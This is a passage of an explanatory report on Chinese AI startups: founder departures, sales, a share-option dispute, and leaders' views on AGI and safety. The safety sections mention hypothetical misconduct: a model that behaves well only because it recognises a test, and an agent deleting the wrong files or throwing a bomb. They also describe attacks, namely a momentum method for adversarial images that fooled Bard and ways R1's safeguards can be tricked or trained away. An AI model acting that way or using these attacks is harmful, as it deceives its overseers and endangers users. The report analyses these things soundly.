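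The law describes a trend among the best models at each date, and the trend may not continue. Two more years at that pace would shrink an 8-billion-parameter model to about 70 million parameters with no loss of ability, which is hard to believe for a model that has to store many facts. Measured density also depends on the benchmarks, so a developer who trains on material that resembles the test questions will raise it without making the model more useful. Developers of small models have as much reason to do this as developers of large ones. Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of the resources a model uses now that models reason at length, because a small model that writes ten times as many tokens may use more of a phone's battery than a larger one that answers directly.

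## Departures, closures and changes of control

All six tigers began by pretraining their own general models, but by 2026 few Chinese companies could still afford to. A recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) estimated that about a dozen companies in China could sustain heavy pretraining. Baichuan and 01.AI stopped competing in general-model pretraining in 2025, and both lost research leaders. Light Year Beyond and Manus were sold, and StepFun changed its chairman and much of its business.

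### Baichuan turns to medicine

Wang Xiaochuan started Baichuan in April 2023 with Chen Weipeng and Xie Jian as technical co-founders. It released its first open-weight model, with 7 billion parameters, that June. Wang talked early on about building an AI doctor, but for the first two years Baichuan mostly competed in general-purpose models.

The first Baichuan co-founder known to have left was Hong Tao, who worked on the business side and had built the company's revenue team. He left in December 2024 for what the company called "personal reasons", according to Jiang in *Chinese AI start-up Baichuan loses co-founder in latest industry shake-up*. Chinese AI firms were in a price war at the time, which probably made his job harder, but nobody has shown that it was why he left.

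Baichuan reorganised two months later. On February 19, 2025 it moved the team that wrote instructions for its models into the algorithm division. On March 3 it closed the unit that sold AI to financial firms, and the staff signed departure agreements the same day. TechNode's *Chinese AI startup Baichuan shifts focus to core business* (2025) relays these details from 36Kr. The company said it wanted to concentrate on its core business and speed up its work in medicine. It pointed to an AI paediatrician, developed with Beijing Children's Hospital, already taking part in consultations on difficult cases. In a letter to all staff that April, Wang called for fewer unnecessary activities.

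Baichuan's technical founders left at about this time. Chinese press reports in March 2025, citing unnamed sources, said that Chen and another co-founder, Jiao Ke, were leaving to start their own companies. AI Proem's *"Four Tigers" Fate Divides, Big Tech Rejoices, Manus Moves to Singapore* (2025) reports that news of Xie also leaving came out in July, with no reason or destination given, and suggests that this might be the beginning of the end for Baichuan as a serious developer of language models.

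Baichuan kept releasing models but built them differently. Baichuan-M2, its August 2025 medical model, started from Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had already pretrained. Baichuan added medical training and reinforcement learning with simulated patients. This work takes skill, but it costs far less than pretraining and needs fewer pretraining specialists.

### 01.AI stops training the largest models

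The best-known departure from 01.AI came before the company changed course. Huang Wenhao, a vice-president who had led pretraining, left for ByteDance in August 2024. Two months later 01.AI released Yi-Lightning, which ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between pairs of anonymous answers. Kai-Fu Lee said the model had cost about $3 million to train on 2,000 Nvidia chips. Huang may have done much of the work on it before leaving, but his exit did not stop the company from finishing a competitive model.

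Lee gave up on the largest models in January 2025. 镜相工作室 puts the cut-off at a trillion parameters. 01.AI set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business, and much of its pretraining team moved to Alibaba. Lee denied press reports that Alibaba had bought the team. He argued publicly that only the largest companies could keep paying for such models, and that a startup had to earn revenue from smaller, cheaper ones.

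After DeepSeek released R1 that month, 01.AI went further and began installing DeepSeek's models for business customers. Lee said he wanted the company to be the first tiger to embrace DeepSeek fully. The choice was striking because he had spent almost two years and a good deal of investors' money building a rival, but it was consistent with his argument about cost.

### The sale of Light Year Beyond

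Light Year Beyond shows how much a young AI company can depend on one person's health. In February 2023 Wang Huiwen announced that he would invest $50 million in a new AI company for a quarter of the shares, leaving the rest for researchers. He had no background in AI, so he bought OneFlow to bring in Yuan Jinhui and a team that already knew how to spread training across many machines.

In late June Wang stepped down from Meituan's board for health reasons, and within days Meituan agreed to buy Light Year Beyond. According to Meituan's stock-exchange filing, the price was about 2.07 billion yuan ($285 million), made up of about $234 million in cash, the assumption of 367 million yuan in debt, and one yuan. Investors got their money back. The filing also listed Light Year Beyond's net cash as about $285 million, so Meituan paid next to nothing for the team and its technology.

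Yuan had joined Light Year Beyond to help train a Chinese answer to ChatGPT, but he did not stay. That August he started SiliconFlow with members of the OneFlow team. It runs trained models for other companies and does not try to build its own. In February 2025, when DeepSeek could not meet demand for its R1 model, SiliconFlow and Huawei's cloud business offered R1 on Huawei's chips.

### Manus, sold and bought back

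Manus never tried to pretrain a large model. Ji Yichao explained why in a July 2025 essay, *Context Engineering for AI Agents*. He had trained language models at his previous startup, and GPT-3 made them obsolete almost overnight. At Manus he worked instead on what context the model receives at each step. A typical task took about 50 tool calls, and the model processed about 100 input tokens for every output token, so most of the cost came from processing the same history repeatedly.

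Model providers charge much less for text they have already processed, but only if it is identical from the first word onwards. Ji's agent therefore adds to its history and never edits it. When a tool should not be used, the agent leaves the tool's description in place and blocks the model from choosing it. If the history grows by 2,000 tokens at each of 50 steps, the model reads 2.55 million tokens in all, which would cost $7.65 at the $3 per million Ji quoted for one of Anthropic's models. With the discounted rate he gave for repeated text, $0.30 per million, the total falls to about $1. He also had the agent save long material to files, keep its failed attempts in the history so that the model would not repeat them, and keep rewriting a to-do list. The list puts the goal near the end of the text, where the model is less likely to lose track of it.

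Manus moved away from China before it was sold. AI Proem reported that by July 2025 it was cutting staff at its Chinese office and hiring in Singapore, often former ByteDance employees. An investment led by the American firm Benchmark in April 2025 had given it a reason to look less Chinese, since the United States restricts American investment in Chinese AI. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for an undisclosed price, which press reports put at more than $2 billion.

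In January 2026 China's commerce ministry opened a review of Manus's sale to Meta, and in April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the deal. Meta had separated its operations from Manus's by June 12, according to Caixin's *T早报｜SpaceX披露每股定价135美元* (2026). Xiao Hong, Manus's founder and chief executive, who had become a vice-president at Meta, bought the company back eight months after selling it, according to the LatePost profile that Zhou translated.

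In October 2026 Manus raised more than $500 million, its first funding since the split. It was reopening its Beijing office, hiring heavily and presenting itself as a maker of personal assistants, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*. Ji's approach probably made the separation easier, because an agent that can run on several companies' models needs less rebuilding when it loses its owner.

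### StepFun after its consumer apps

StepFun kept training large models, so its departures need a different explanation from those at Baichuan and 01.AI. In March 2024 Jiang Daxin launched two products, the assistant Yuewen and the role-playing app Maopaoya, and said the company would concentrate on consumers. The staff believed in a "data flywheel", in which user data would improve the model and a better model would attract more users. StepFun spent several million yuan a month advertising each product.

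StepFun's apps did not attract many users. In December 2024 ByteDance's Doubao had about 75 million monthly users and Moonshot's Kimi had 21 million, while StepFun's Yuewen was not among the ten largest assistants. According to 镜相工作室, the team also found that data from casual chats with fictional characters did little to improve the model at harder tasks. StepFun stopped most advertising for Maopaoya the same December and merged the app's team into Yuewen's. It decided in March 2025 to drop Maopaoya and closed it in September.

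Zhang Xinhao, the partner in charge of consumer products, left around June 2025 to start his own company. Explaining his departure in 2026, he said that a model company exists to improve its model, and that people working on products could do almost nothing to raise the limit of the model's intelligence.

Duan Nan, a Tech Fellow who had initially led the work on video generation, left in the same month, and some of the core video team went with him. According to press reports, he was going to the e-commerce company JD.com. His exit is harder to explain by a change of plan. Jiang's roadmap had always run from separate models for text, images and sound to a single model that could both understand and generate them, and eventually to a simulation of the physical world. Jiang was still defending that plan in May 2025, a month before Duan left.

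StepFun appointed Yin Qi chairman on January 26, 2026. Yin, a co-founder of Megvii, had helped plan StepFun's strategy and staffing in 2023. At Megvii, he had seen the consequences of waiting too long to go public. The company applied to list in Shanghai in March 2021, lost more than 10 billion yuan while it waited, and withdrew its application in November 2024.

Yin also chairs Qianli Technology, which makes driving software for cars. Gasgoo described his holding both posts as a way to connect StepFun's models with hardware, and Qianli was already using the models in its driver-assistance work. Under Yin, StepFun raised about 5 billion yuan in January and nearly $2.5 billion more by May. It also began preparing to list in Hong Kong but had not listed by early December. In October it started selling its own phone for 3,999 yuan. Its models were already in more than 42 million phones from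 other makers, but those makers had some control over what the models could do.

### The dispute over StepFun's share options

Many of StepFun's early engineers took a pay cut in return for options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a price set in advance. Half of the options vested after two years and another quarter after each of the next two, at which point they were the employee's to keep. An employee who joined in the summer of 2023 and left two years later would have kept half, while one who joined that December and left in June 2025 would normally have kept none.

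The options were for shares in StepFun Technology Limited, a Cayman Islands company. Chinese startups often put such a company at the top of the group so that foreign funds can invest easily, which is called a red-chip structure. To prepare for its listing, StepFun dismantled this structure and became a Chinese joint-stock company. Current employees could move to a new share plan, but former employees were left with rights in a company that no longer headed the group.

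In the spring of 2026 StepFun contacted at least 30 former employees and offered to buy their options for 49 yuan each, or about $7, less than the $10 reference price in some of the 2023 agreements. It later raised the offer to $10. Talks broke down, and at least ten former employees sued in Beijing and Shanghai, four of them told Yang Zirui of Caixin (*阶跃星辰回购离职员工期权引发诉讼*, 2026). At least eight want their options transferred to the Chinese company, then either bought at its current value or kept until it lists. Two others want a cash price above $10. Most of the former employees left in 2025, when StepFun was in difficulty, some of them unwillingly. According to Caixin, StepFun did not buy back their options when their agreements required it to.

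The claimants have a strong point about timing. StepFun was worth about $1 billion when they signed and $10 billion after its May 2026 funding, so a buyback at the agreed time would probably have been cheaper for the company and caused less resentment. But when a company issues new shares, the value of each share rises less than the value of the company. If StepFun had doubled its share count while raising money, each share would be worth only five times as much. Investors' shares also usually carry rights that employees' shares lack, such as the right to be paid first if the company is sold. *阶跃星辰困在期权诉讼里* (2026), a commentary by the self-published outlet 陆玖商业评论, accepts these points but argues that they do not let the company set a new price for vested options on its own.

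StepFun has set aside nearly 100 million yuan for the buyback. At $10 an option, that would cover about 1.4 million options. At ten times that price, the same number would cost about 1 billion yuan, a fifth of what the company raised in January. StepFun could afford that, but it would set an expensive precedent just before a listing.

Early court results seem to favour StepFun, though the evidence is thin. DoNews's *阶跃星辰前员工集体起诉期权回购纠纷* (2026), a brief written by software, reports that Shanghai courts have heard three cases, in which some claimants withdrew and others lost at first instance. A Beijing court heard three more on October 14 and had not ruled by early December. Six cases would fit Caixin's account if the two employees asking only for a higher price sued separately.

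### Why some companies kept their founders

Moonshot is the most useful comparison because it also changed course. It cut its advertising budget in 2025 after DeepSeek's success, and began publishing the weights of its models. Yet all four founders named by The Wire China were still there that September and still in their posts in July 2026. Jiang mentions high-level departures from Moonshot in 2024, but the people who left were not founders.

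Investors in Recurrent AI, the earlier company of Moonshot founders Yang Zhilin and Zhang Yutao, began arbitration against them in November 2024. The investors claimed that the pair had started Moonshot without the required consent, but soon withdrew the case.

DeepSeek has also been stable. The recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews said core departures had been rare until one person recently left to start a company. That may slightly overstate its stability, since Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher, had by then taken charge of Xiaomi's large models, bringing in a new team of a few dozen people. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 with Yan Junjie still in charge.

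The table lists the main departures alongside the changes at each company. For people who left quietly, it gives the date of the first press report.

| Company | Change | Left before the change | Left after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | Reorganisation around medicine, February–March 2025 | Hong Tao, December 2024 | Chen Weipeng and Jiao Ke, March 2025; Xie Jian, July 2025 |
| 01.AI | End of the largest training runs, January 2025 | Huang Wenhao, August 2024 | Much of the pretraining team |
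| Light Year Beyond | Sale to Meituan, June 2023 | Wang Huiwen, who fell ill | Yuan Jinhui, by August 2023 |
| StepFun | Retreat from consumer apps, from December 2024 | No senior exit known | Zhang Xinhao and Duan Nan, June 2025 |
| Moonshot | Cut in advertising, 2025 | Some senior staff, 2024 | No founder by July 2026 |

Most of the technical departures at Baichuan and 01.AI followed the decision to do less pretraining, but this is only weak evidence that the change in strategy caused them. People usually decide to leave months before the press finds out, and they often know about a change of plan long before the company announces it. Huang may have left 01.AI because he saw that its largest models had no future, or because ByteDance had far more chips to offer.

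The comparison with Moonshot is more informative. When Moonshot cut its advertising, its researchers still had large models to train, and arguably more money to train them with, whereas the cuts at Baichuan and 01.AI took that work away. The effect of losing the work is hard to separate from the effect of pay, because a company that can keep pretraining can usually also pay people to stay. According to ChinaTechNews, one large technology company offered engineers at the leading model startups triple their salaries in late 2025, and the startups had to raise packages to about 10 million yuan a year to keep them. The figures come from recruiters, who benefit from talk of rising pay, but even half that amount would be difficult for a company with little revenue.

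Duan Nan's departure from StepFun doesn't fit this explanation well. The company was still training large models and promising to generate video. It was also short of users and had not yet raised its 2026 funding, so he may have doubted that his team would get enough chips. Neither he nor StepFun has given a detailed public account.

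## What the technical leaders say about AGI and safety

Tang Jie sets the highest bar for AGI. In his July 2026 letter to staff, he said it must produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. Liang Wenfeng's test is a model that can develop its own successor, and MiniMax's is an agent that can pass for a human. Since hardly any human could pass Tang's test, a system could pass MiniMax's without discovering anything, and the companies could disagree for years about whether AGI had arrived.

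MiniMax's definition of AGI comes from Mars Xue, a vice-president who spoke at the 2026 Shanghai Forum, rather than from Yan Junjie. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Xue (2026) described a broader version that includes images, video and sound, and said this was why MiniMax had trained models for all of them from the start. Xue also listed five levels of progress, close to a scale OpenAI used in 2024, and thought coding models were nearing the third. Yan told a Shanghai conference in July 2025 that AGI would certainly come and should not belong to any single organisation.

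| Speaker | Date and occasion | What AGI would do | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | July 2026, letter to staff | Produce original knowledge on the level of relativity | Long tasks, groups of agents, self-training |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Mid-2026, investor meeting (unconfirmed transcript) | Develop the next version of itself | Reasoning, agents, continual learning, self-improvement, robots |
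| Jiang Daxin, StepFun | 2024–25, talks and interviews | Work out the laws of the world | Simulating the world, exploring it, inducing its laws |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | February 2024, interview | No single test given | Long context, a general way to represent the world, self-generated data |
| Mars Xue, MiniMax | 2026, Shanghai Forum | Pass for human in words, images and sound | Chat, reasoning, agents, innovation, running organisations |

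### Learning on the job

Yu (2023) reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that DeepSeek set out to build human-level AI. In July 2024 Liang told Yu that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. He had no agreed roadmap then, only bets on three areas: mathematics and code, language, and multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text).

By mid-2026 Liang had a definite order, which he explained in a four-hour online meeting with the investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. A Chinese transcript leaked that July. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) translates the questions and answers, with a warning that Liang has not confirmed the recording.

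In the transcript, Liang described reasoning as the step for 2025 and agents as the step for 2026. He thought AI already outperformed people when it had complete instructions and all the relevant background, but nobody in an office can supply all of that. After spending two months learning how the company works, a new employee can act on a request to fetch a colleague named Wang, while a model needs to be told who Wang is, where he sits and how to approach him. Liang therefore put continual learning next, but admitted that nobody had found a method that really worked. The difficulty is that a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, and changing them to add new knowledge can damage what the model already knows.

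Yang Zhilin proposed a different solution in an interview that ChinaTalk translated as *Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI* (2024). He argued that every problem is ultimately a problem of long context, and that a model able to read a billion tokens at once would overcome the difficulties of the time. On this view the model doesn't have to change, because it can reread its whole history with a user. An employee who takes in 10,000 words an hour for eight hours a day would get through 3.2 million words in 40 working days, which would fit easily into a billion tokens. But rereading takes more computation as the history grows, and a model that has stored two months of conversation hasn't necessarily become good at a job. According to ChinaTalk, at the January 2026 AGI-Next conference in Beijing, Tang named continual learning, memory and multimodality as possible sources of a breakthrough that he was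 confident would come that year.

The leaders agree more about the next stage, in which AI helps to develop AI. Liang wants each DeepSeek model to be useful first to DeepSeek's own researchers, because he thinks that is the fastest way to AGI. Tang's plan includes fully self-training models. Xue thought that by the end of 2025 coding models had begun to speed up work on their successors. Yang had compared AI to a box with a power cable and a data cable, and wanted to unplug the data cable so that the model could learn from data it made itself. He acknowledged that this was fairly easy for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, but that nobody had a complete solution for other subjects.

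Liang expected self-improvement to keep speeding up, without a critical point. If one model takes ten months to build and each new model cuts the time needed for the next by a fifth, the second takes eight months, the third 6.4 and the tenth about 1.3. No single step is dramatic, but people have less and less time to examine each model before the next arrives. In reality, chip supply and the length of experiments would slow this down.

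### Video, code and the physical world

Liang refuses to work on video generation. He told the investors that it was a good business but had little to do with raising the limit of intelligence, and he said the same, for now, of 3D generation and world models, which simulate how an environment behaves. Multimodality, one of his three bets in 2024, had become a component planned for later versions of DeepSeek V4. He reasoned that a method for training agents can be proved on text and code alone, even if the resulting model can't do some tasks. Robots come last in his plan because he hopes AI will do most of the work of building them.

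StepFun takes nearly the opposite view. Jiang Daxin and Zhu Yibo have described three stages, in which a model simulates the world, explores it and infers its laws. The first two correspond roughly to pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the third is closer to what a scientist does. Huanqiu's *阶跃星辰姜大昕:智能终端Agent将开启AI新纪元* reported that in February 2025 Jiang named multimodality and slow, step-by-step thinking as the two things an agent needs. That May he told Zhang (2025), of the news service TMTPOST, that the single model he planned for all media was a step towards AGI.

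StepFun's Zhang Xiangyu doubts that code is the final representation of the world. If he is right, Liang's order of steps has a weakness, because skills learned where a computer can check every answer might not transfer to tasks where it can't. A program can describe a chess position exactly and check whether a move is legal, but nobody can write down all the rules for folding a shirt or calming an angry customer. However, StepFun has not yet shown that learning to generate video improves a model's reasoning, and video takes a lot of computing. Tang's position lies between the two. He called multimodality a priority for 2026, for the practical reason that an agent has to see a screen to do long tasks on a phone or computer.

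They also disagreed about whether a company needs a popular product to reach AGI. Yang thought in 2024 that a company that cared too little about its users might never get there, because data from those users would eventually drive progress. Xue said in 2026 that user traffic no longer mattered much, and Liang compared the consumer market to sesame seeds, not worth stopping to pick up when there were watermelons ahead. StepFun was disappointed by the data from its chat app, which supports Xue and Liang's view, though records of agents doing real work may be more useful than casual conversation.

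### The shortage of chips

Liang blamed the gap with the United States almost entirely on computing power. He estimated that the largest American models activate about 800 billion parameters for each token, which is a guess, since American companies do not publish such numbers. He put the largest Chinese models at only tens of billions, but Moonshot's K3 soon exceeded that with 104 billion. He thought DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s to train a model with 800 billion active parameters, not counting chips for research.

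At the time DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 chips from Nvidia's older H series, most of them newly delivered. Huawei had promised it 16,000 Ascend 950s, equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's newer chips at Liang's rate of four to one. He therefore planned to keep experimenting at the current size, and hoped at best to start training a model with about 150 billion active parameters by the end of 2026.

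Liang was talking to people whose money would pay for these chips, so he had reason to describe the problem as one that money could solve. In 2024, when he wasn't raising funds, he told Yu that money had never been the problem and that bans on exporting advanced chips were. The statements are compatible, but his emphasis changed with his audience.

The transcript also contains errors that affect its meaning. In The Low Down's translation, Liang says that catching up with the "office" level is fairly certain, while catching up with the "MILES" level is only a goal. An editor's note identifies MILES as DeepSeek's own training software, but DeepSeek would hardly need to catch up with its own software. The words are more likely garbled versions of Opus and Mythos, two of Anthropic's models. If so, Liang expected to match Opus and was unsure about Mythos. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports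 that he reacted to the leak by pausing a new funding round, which suggests that the document is broadly genuine but doesn't confirm any particular sentence.

### Tang's letter on safety

Tang's July letter is the fullest statement on safety by any of these leaders. In it, Tang announced a plan called "Touch High", which puts AGI research ahead of short-term revenue. TechNode, citing LatePost, lists the plan's four technical priorities as long tasks, autonomous agent systems, full self-training and "extreme safety governance". Tang wanted Zhipu to build values into the model itself, spend heavily on mechanistic interpretability, and advance alignment research, which aims to make models pursue what people intend, at the same pace as capability.

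Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to a concept, such as deception or a particular city. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. If developers understood enough of these patterns, they could in principle notice when a model was behaving well only because it had recognised a test. So far, researchers can explain only a small part of what a large model does.

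Yang saw much less need for such work in 2024. He said interpretability was about trust, and that a model that never made things up would not need it. He also counted a model's written reasoning as a form of interpretability and expected alignment to improve with the right data, as other abilities do. His argument about trust makes more sense for a chatbot that answers questions than for an agent, which can report every fact correctly and still delete the wrong files. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what actually determined its choice. Tang's remarks in January had been closer to Yang's. He hoped models would learn to explain their own behaviour, whereas mechanistic interpretability gives researchers a way to check such explanations.

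Two of Tang's priorities conflict, because a model that trains itself leaves people fewer chances to inspect what it is learning, and alignment research would have to move faster to keep up. The promise is hard to judge because, as far as is publicly known, Zhipu has not said which test results would make it delay a model. Nor has it published a budget or research programme that clearly followed from the letter. Interpretability research can easily take more than five months, so it is too early to call the promise empty. Zhipu is also a listed company, and Tang must have known that investors might read his letter to staff.

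### What the other leaders have said about danger

At AGI-Next, Yang quoted a conversation with Moonshot's Kimi about why people should keep developing AGI. Kimi's answer was that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. ChinaTalk's English version only summarises the talk, so it is unclear whether Yang also discussed precautions. In the closing speech that day, Zhang Bo, the senior Tsinghua scientist who supervised Zhu Jun's doctorate, described a contradiction between wanting AI to take on harder tasks and fearing that it would surpass us.

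Lin Junyang, who was then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models and not at a startup, gave the most specific warning. He looked forward to models that decide for themselves what to do, but worried more about them doing the wrong thing than saying it. His extreme example was a model throwing a bomb into a conference venue. He compared training to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities. The remark appears in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026). ChinaTalk cut the discussion by half and left the remark out, so someone who read only that version could easily conclude that nobody on the panel had raised the subject.

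ChinaTalk observes that the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four hours with investors. The investors asked mostly about chips, revenue and competition. DeepSeek's mission statement does not mention safety either, according to the introduction to the English translation of Yu's 2024 interview. But DeepSeek's *Nature* paper on R1 has a section on safety, in which Liang and his colleagues warned that users could trick the model into giving dangerous instructions, and that better reasoning could make those instructions more practical.

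Jiang, Zhu Yibo, Zhang Xiangyu and Yan have made no widely known, detailed public statements about catastrophic risk. They may hold firm views that no interviewer has asked about.

### Whether open weights make AI safer

Tang argued in his letter that openness makes AI safer, and there is a good case for this. Mechanistic interpretability requires access to a model's parameters, so outside researchers can use it on Zhipu's open models but not on closed ones. Openness also lets more people find faults and prevents any single company from controlling the technology.

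A company cannot recall model weights once it has published them. If it finds a dangerous ability in a model that runs only on its own servers, it can withdraw the model, block certain requests or ban an account. It has no such control over copies that other people have downloaded. The R1 researchers reported that their model was noticeably safer with a separate system screening its conversations, but someone who downloads the weights can leave that system out. The researchers also acknowledged that further training could remove the protections inside the model.

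This makes Tang's wish to build values into the model more important for an open developer, since those values are the only safeguard always released with the weights, but it also shows how limited that safeguard is. For a moderately capable model, the benefit of outside study may well exceed the risk. The balance changes if the model can help make a weapon or train its own successor. Tang's argument is weakest for this kind of system, which his plan is meant to produce. A company could instead give selected researchers access to such a model without releasing the weights to everyone.

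Liang supports open weights for other reasons. He told Yu in 2024 that openness was more a cultural act than a commercial one and that it attracted talented people. In 2026 he added a business argument. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its servers in ten months, so over five years the servers bring in about six times what they cost. He believed that other companies running the same model had higher costs and could not undercut DeepSeek. He expected to publish even his strongest models. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) reports that he regards products as secondary to AGI. None of these statements addresses what happens if a published model turns out to be dangerous.

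### Safety research and signed commitments

Zhu Jun of Shengshu has the longest record of published safety research among these leaders, most of it from his Tsinghua group and not from the company. The group studies adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that make a network see something else. An attacker usually finds the changes by following the network's gradient, which shows how to alter each pixel to increase the error. Zhu's group added momentum:

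new direction = μ × previous direction + current gradient ÷ its size

The number μ sets how much of the earlier direction to keep. This steadies the search, so the altered image is more likely to fool networks the attacker has never seen. The method helped the group win all three parts of an international contest on attack and defence in 2017. In 2023 the group used altered images to make Google's Bard chatbot misdescribe pictures 22% of the time, without access to Bard's parameters. The group has since worked on training language models to reason about the risks of a request before answering. This research deals mainly with hostile users, and less with the danger that a capable agent might pursue the wrong goal by itself.

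StepFun has a joint research institute with safety on its agenda, but it is not known how many people or chips will go to safety work.

Several of the companies have also signed joint safety commitments. In May 2024 Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The signatories agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They were to publish their plans by a summit in Paris in February 2025, but none of the three Chinese startups met that deadline. In December 2024 DeepSeek and Zhipu were among 17 companies that signed a Chinese industry alliance's commitments to maintain safety teams, test their models, protect data and be more open about risks. Both sets of commitments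 are voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.
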